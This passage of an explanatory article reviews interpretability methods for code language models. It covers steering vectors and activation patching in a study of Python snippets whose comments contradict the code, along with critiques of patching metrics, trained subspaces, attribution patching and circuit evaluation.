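Steering may also put a model into a state that never occurs in normal use. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, under realistic assumptions, almost surely no prompt produces exactly the same hidden state as steering. The proof covers vectors calculated from differences between averages. Intuitively, prompts are sequences of tokens, so they can reach only isolated points in a continuous space, and adding a vector generally won't land exactly on one of them.

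Requiring an exact match is very strict, though, because a steered state could differ from a natural one by a billionth and still count as unreachable. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, ask the more useful question of whether the difference matters. They found that several common interventions, including one based on mean differences, push hidden states outside their natural distribution. This is harmless if the deviation doesn't affect what later layers compute. But in examples they constructed, an unnatural state activated a hidden pathway that produced the expected answer, which would falsely confirm a researcher's hypothesis.

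If something similar happened here, the steered model would predict the right type through a computation it never uses on real programs. To check this, researchers could first measure how far the steered hidden states lie from those of ordinary code. They could also replace straight-line steering with the method in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), which moves hidden states along a curve that stays among natural ones.

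Another useful test would be to subtract the vector from the model's activations on programs it gets right. If adding the vector activates the mechanism, subtracting it should cause errors similar to those that follow the edits. The direction is worth checking because some steering vectors may have the opposite of the intended effect, according to *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026).

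### What steering adds to a probe

A probe like those in *TypeProbe* may compute part of the answer itself, but with steering, the model's own later layers produce the answer. Recovery across at least 20 types is therefore better evidence than probe accuracy that the model can use the information.

The experiment doesn't show what that information is or where the model keeps it. The correct type might already be in the hidden state before steering, or later layers might retrieve it from the rest of the program. The experiment adds the same vector to the hidden states for every program, so the vector can't isolate the part of a hidden state that distinguishes `float` from `str`. Activation patching can test this more directly by copying hidden states from a program whose correct type is different.

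## Patching hidden states when names and code disagree

*A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues, 2026) tests models on short Python programs whose names or comments contradict the code, and uses activation patching to find which hidden states change a model's answer.

### Three versions of each snippet

They wrote 45 snippets in three versions each. Here is an aligned version modelled on their illustration:

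```python
# Check whether n is even.
def compute(n):
    return n % 2 == 0

print(compute(4))
```

The program prints `True`. One conflicting version changes `even` to `odd`, so the comment suggests `False` but the program still prints `True`. The other keeps `even` and changes `0` to `1`, so the program prints `False`.

Each conflicting version differs from the aligned one in only one or two places, and all four models split the old and new text into the same number of tokens, so length can't be a confounder or a mediator. Pairing also rules out the snippet's difficulty as an explanation, because a confusing loop is equally confusing in both versions. When only the comment changes, the right answer stays the same, so any loss of accuracy is an effect of the new words. But changing the code also changes the right answer, so a model that tends to answer `True` could lose accuracy even if the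 comment had no effect on its answers.

Words with the same number of tokens aren't necessarily equally common, and `odd` might be harder for a model than `even` in any program. A fourth version with both `odd` and `1` would test this, because its comment and code agree. If models did well on it, the conflict between comment and code would be the likely cause of the losses.

### Losses on both tasks

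The models had to predict each program's output and, separately, write three test assertions for the function, such as `assert compute(4) == True`. These are the percentages of correct outputs and of assertions that passed:

| Model | Outputs: aligned | Cue changed | Code changed | Tests: aligned | Cue changed | Code changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 88.9 | 44.4 | 42.2 | 81.5 | 49.6 | 37.1 |
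| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.4 | 64.4 | 44.4 | 89.6 | 71.1 | 48.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 73.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 77.8 | 50.7 | 34.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.8 | 35.6 | 33.3 | 83.0 | 62.5 | 52.7 |

When a name or comment conflicted with the code, accuracy fell by 39.7 points on average for outputs and by about 32 points for tests. All sixteen drops were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

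For outputs, Abdelsalam and colleagues used McNemar's test, which counts only the snippets where a model was right on one version and wrong on the other. Llama's loss of 20 points after cue changes is nine snippets, and the reported effect size implies that no snippet changed from wrong to right. If both directions were equally likely, a split this uneven would have a probability of 2 × (1/2)⁹, or about 0.004. For tests, they used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which also uses the size of each difference.

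Up to 49% of the outputs on conflicting programs matched the misleading cue. This figure is hard to interpret because a program that prints `True` or `False` has only one wrong answer, which always matches the cue. The assertions are more informative, since 18 to 42% followed the cue and only 9 to 23% were wrong in some other way. Up to 15% of assertions passed under both interpretations. For example, an assertion that `add(2, 2)` returns 4 passes whether the function adds or multiplies.

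### Pairs that had to fool a model

A pair entered the dataset only if at least one of the four models got the aligned version right and followed the cue on the conflicting one. This rule guarantees that at least a quarter of the models' answers go from right to wrong, whatever effect a conflict typically has.

Suppose conflicts had no effect, and each model got any version right with probability 0.75, independently of everything else. If every wrong answer matched the cue, a model would go from right to wrong on 33% of the selected pairs and from wrong to right on 15%, so accuracy would seem to fall by 18 points.

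The real loss is more than twice as large, and some of the splits are completely one-sided, so selection probably can't explain all of it. But the significance tests overstate the evidence because they don't account for selection. Scoring each model only on pairs that had fooled one of the other models would give a cleaner estimate. The unit-test results are less exposed to this problem, because the selection used only output prediction.

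The rates are also weak evidence about ordinary code, where comments usually agree with the program. Abdelsalam and colleagues present their results as evidence that conflicts can affect models and caution that larger models may behave differently.

### One patch, step by step

In their worked example, the source is the version with `odd` and the destination is the version with `even`. A patch goes as follows:

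1. Run the source and save every token's hidden state at every layer.
2. Run the destination and record the model's scores for `True` and `False`.
3. Run the destination again, but at one layer replace one token's hidden state with the saved state from the same position in the source. The later layers continue from there.
4. Measure how far the scores have moved towards those of the source.

The researchers repeat this for every layer and every token from the first change onwards, then swap the source and destination. Token matching is essential here too, because otherwise the same position could hold different parts of the two programs.

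The scores are logits, the numbers that a model converts into probabilities. Let m be the logit of `False` minus the logit of `True`. The usual measure of recovered preference is

recovery = (m_patched − m_destination) / (m_source − m_destination)

Suppose m is −3 for the destination and +1 for the source. If a patch raises the destination's m to −1, the recovery is 2/4 = 0.5. The model still answers `True`, but m has moved halfway to the source's value. Abdelsalam and colleagues require a gap of at least 0.1 between source and destination, since dividing by a tiny gap would make trivial changes look large.

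On Qwen2.5, recovery was high at the changed word in the early layers, then at the `0`, and finally at the last token. The `0` is the same in both programs, so its hidden state can differ only through information from the comment. The patch shows that this information affects the answer, which a large attention weight from `0` to `odd` would not show.

### Early, middle and late layers

The same pattern held across 720 sets of patches. "Carriers" are unchanged tokens that lie between the edit and the end of the prompt and have a recovery of at least 0.3. The models have 28 or 32 layers.

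| Place | Layer with the highest recovery (median) | Median recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Changed word or code | about 2 | 1.01 |
| Carriers | 10–11 | 0.52 |
| Last token | 23–26 | 1.00 |

The median set had just one carrier. For unit tests, carriers appeared both in the prompt and in the assertion the model had begun to write, and recovery was highest around layers 8–10 and 11–13.

The results in the first and last rows are close to guaranteed. If two programs differ in one word, replacing that word's state before the first layer is the same as editing the program, so recovery must be 1. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proves that patching the last token after the last layer reproduces the source's output exactly. The order of the stages is also mostly expected, because information has to start at the edit and finish at the last token. The main findings are which tokens in between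 carry the difference and how few there are. The carriers' median of 0.52 partly reflects the cut-off, which excludes anything below 0.3.

A recovery slightly above 1 isn't necessarily an error. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) argues that recovery can't legitimately exceed 1, but Tanyel and Ayvaz measured about 1.2 when they patched two words in a small model. The first paper also treats full recovery at every layer as a sign of a faulty patch. This is a more useful check, and the results for code don't show that pattern.

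### What a carrier contains

The state at `0` might represent a clash between the comment and the code, an expected answer of `False`, or just the presence of the word `odd` nearby. Patching copies all of these at once. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), a positive result identifies states that carry the difference between two prompts, but doesn't support claims about other kinds of prompts.

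Another control could use a comment such as "An odd little check on n", which contains the word "odd" but not its numerical meaning. If patching in the state at `0` from that program shifted the answer just as much, the state would probably encode the word rather than the concept.

Patching one token at a time can also miss tokens that carry relevant information. If the model needs information from two tokens together, replacing either alone may do nothing. *PatchLens* (2026), a guide for non-experts, therefore concludes too quickly from an unchanged output that the information is elsewhere. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves for an idealised model that when several tokens instead carry the same information, patching one can flip a decision even though removing any one changes nothing. High recovery shows that a state can shift the answer,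 but the model might not need that state.

### Choice of metric and contrast

Patching results can depend heavily on how researchers corrupt the input and measure the effect. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, studied how GPT-2 XL recalls facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. The peak effect of patching was two to five times as high when they corrupted the landmark's name with random noise as when they swapped in another landmark. With swapped landmarks, patching at the last token of the name had 4.33 times the effect of patching at the middle tokens when they measured probability, but only 1.22 times when they measured the difference in logits.

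They recommend swapping in similar text of equal length, because noise puts the model in an unnatural state, and measuring logit differences, because measuring probability can miss components that work against the right answer. Abdelsalam and colleagues followed both recommendations.

Logit differences also have a weakness, which Heimersheim and Nanda point out. A patch that merely damages the model can leave the two answers equally likely. In the example above, m would rise from −3 to 0, for a recovery of 0.75, and in the reverse direction it would fall from +1 to 0, for a recovery of 0.25. These two values always sum to 1, so pure damage gives an average of 0.5, which is close to the carriers' median. Damage is an unlikely explanation, because the copied states come from almost identical programs. Copying states from a version with an irrelevant change to the comment would test for it directly.

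### Patches that create their own effect

Some researchers patch only one direction within a hidden state, and train that direction to have the largest possible effect. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this can mislead. Its toy network turns an input x into three hidden values (x, 0, x), then sums them with weights 0, 2 and 1. The output is therefore x, and it comes entirely from the third value.

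Suppose the source input is 5 and the destination input is 1, and we patch along the direction that combines the first two values equally. The hidden values become (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch used variation in the first value, which the output ignores, to switch on the second value, which is normally always 0, so it only appears to have found where the network stores x.

They found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small. Patching a trained direction in one component reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, while patching the whole component slightly increased it. When they removed the part of the direction that has no effect on later computation, the reduction was only 13.5%.

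Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this test also rejects good explanations. In the toy network, the third value does carry x, but removing the ignored part of its direction leaves only 20% of the effect. They also note that the GPT-2 patch changed at most 4.2% of the answers. The criticism is fair, but a large effect from a trained direction still isn't good evidence that the model normally uses that direction.

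Tanyel and Ayvaz found that training itself accounts for much of the effect of trained directions. These directions often changed the output more than the whole hidden state did, and most of the excess disappeared when training no longer rewarded ever larger effects. This objection hardly applies to the study by Abdelsalam and colleagues, who copied whole hidden states and trained nothing, but it would matter if a later study searched their carriers for a "conflict direction".

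### Shortcuts and circuits

Exact patching is slow because each place to patch needs its own run, and a 200-token program in a 32-layer model has 6,400 of them. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from one backward pass by multiplying the change in each state by the gradient of the output with respect to that state.

The estimate is exact only if the rest of the network responds linearly. Suppose the output is a², and a patch raises a from 1 to 2. The output actually changes by 3, but the gradient at a = 1 is 2, so the estimate is 2 × 1 = 2. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) found that the average error for the five most important components was 7 to 69% of the range of true effects, depending on the model and task. One attention head ranked 7th by true effect but 27th by the estimate.

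Their remedy adds a second-order term. In the example, this term is ½ × 2 × 1² = 1, which makes the estimate exact. In GPT-2, the correction cut the error on one task from 18% to 12%, or to 3% when they applied it in five small steps. But a single step can overshoot, and on one task in another model it more than doubled the error. Abdelsalam and colleagues' results don't have this error because they used exact patching, the standard that Zhang and Wang compare against.

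They suggest using their carriers to start the search for circuits, the sets of connected components that perform a task. Researchers usually test a circuit by replacing all the signals outside it and checking whether the output stays close to the original. But when Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of equal-sized circuits in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, the circuit with the better score reproduced the model's answers less well in 13.2 to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the search method. On one of their tasks, completing Python documentation, a published circuit matched the model's answers only 34% of the time.

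Geng and colleagues blame the replaced signals, which give the remaining components inputs they wouldn't normally get. Restoring some of the original signals reversed the wrong preference in 96 of 100 selected cases. However, they also replace the signals outside a circuit when measuring how well it reproduces the answers, so that measure isn't fully independent. Patching a single token leaves most of the model's computation in place and isn't meant to identify a complete circuit, so the carriers can still show where to look.
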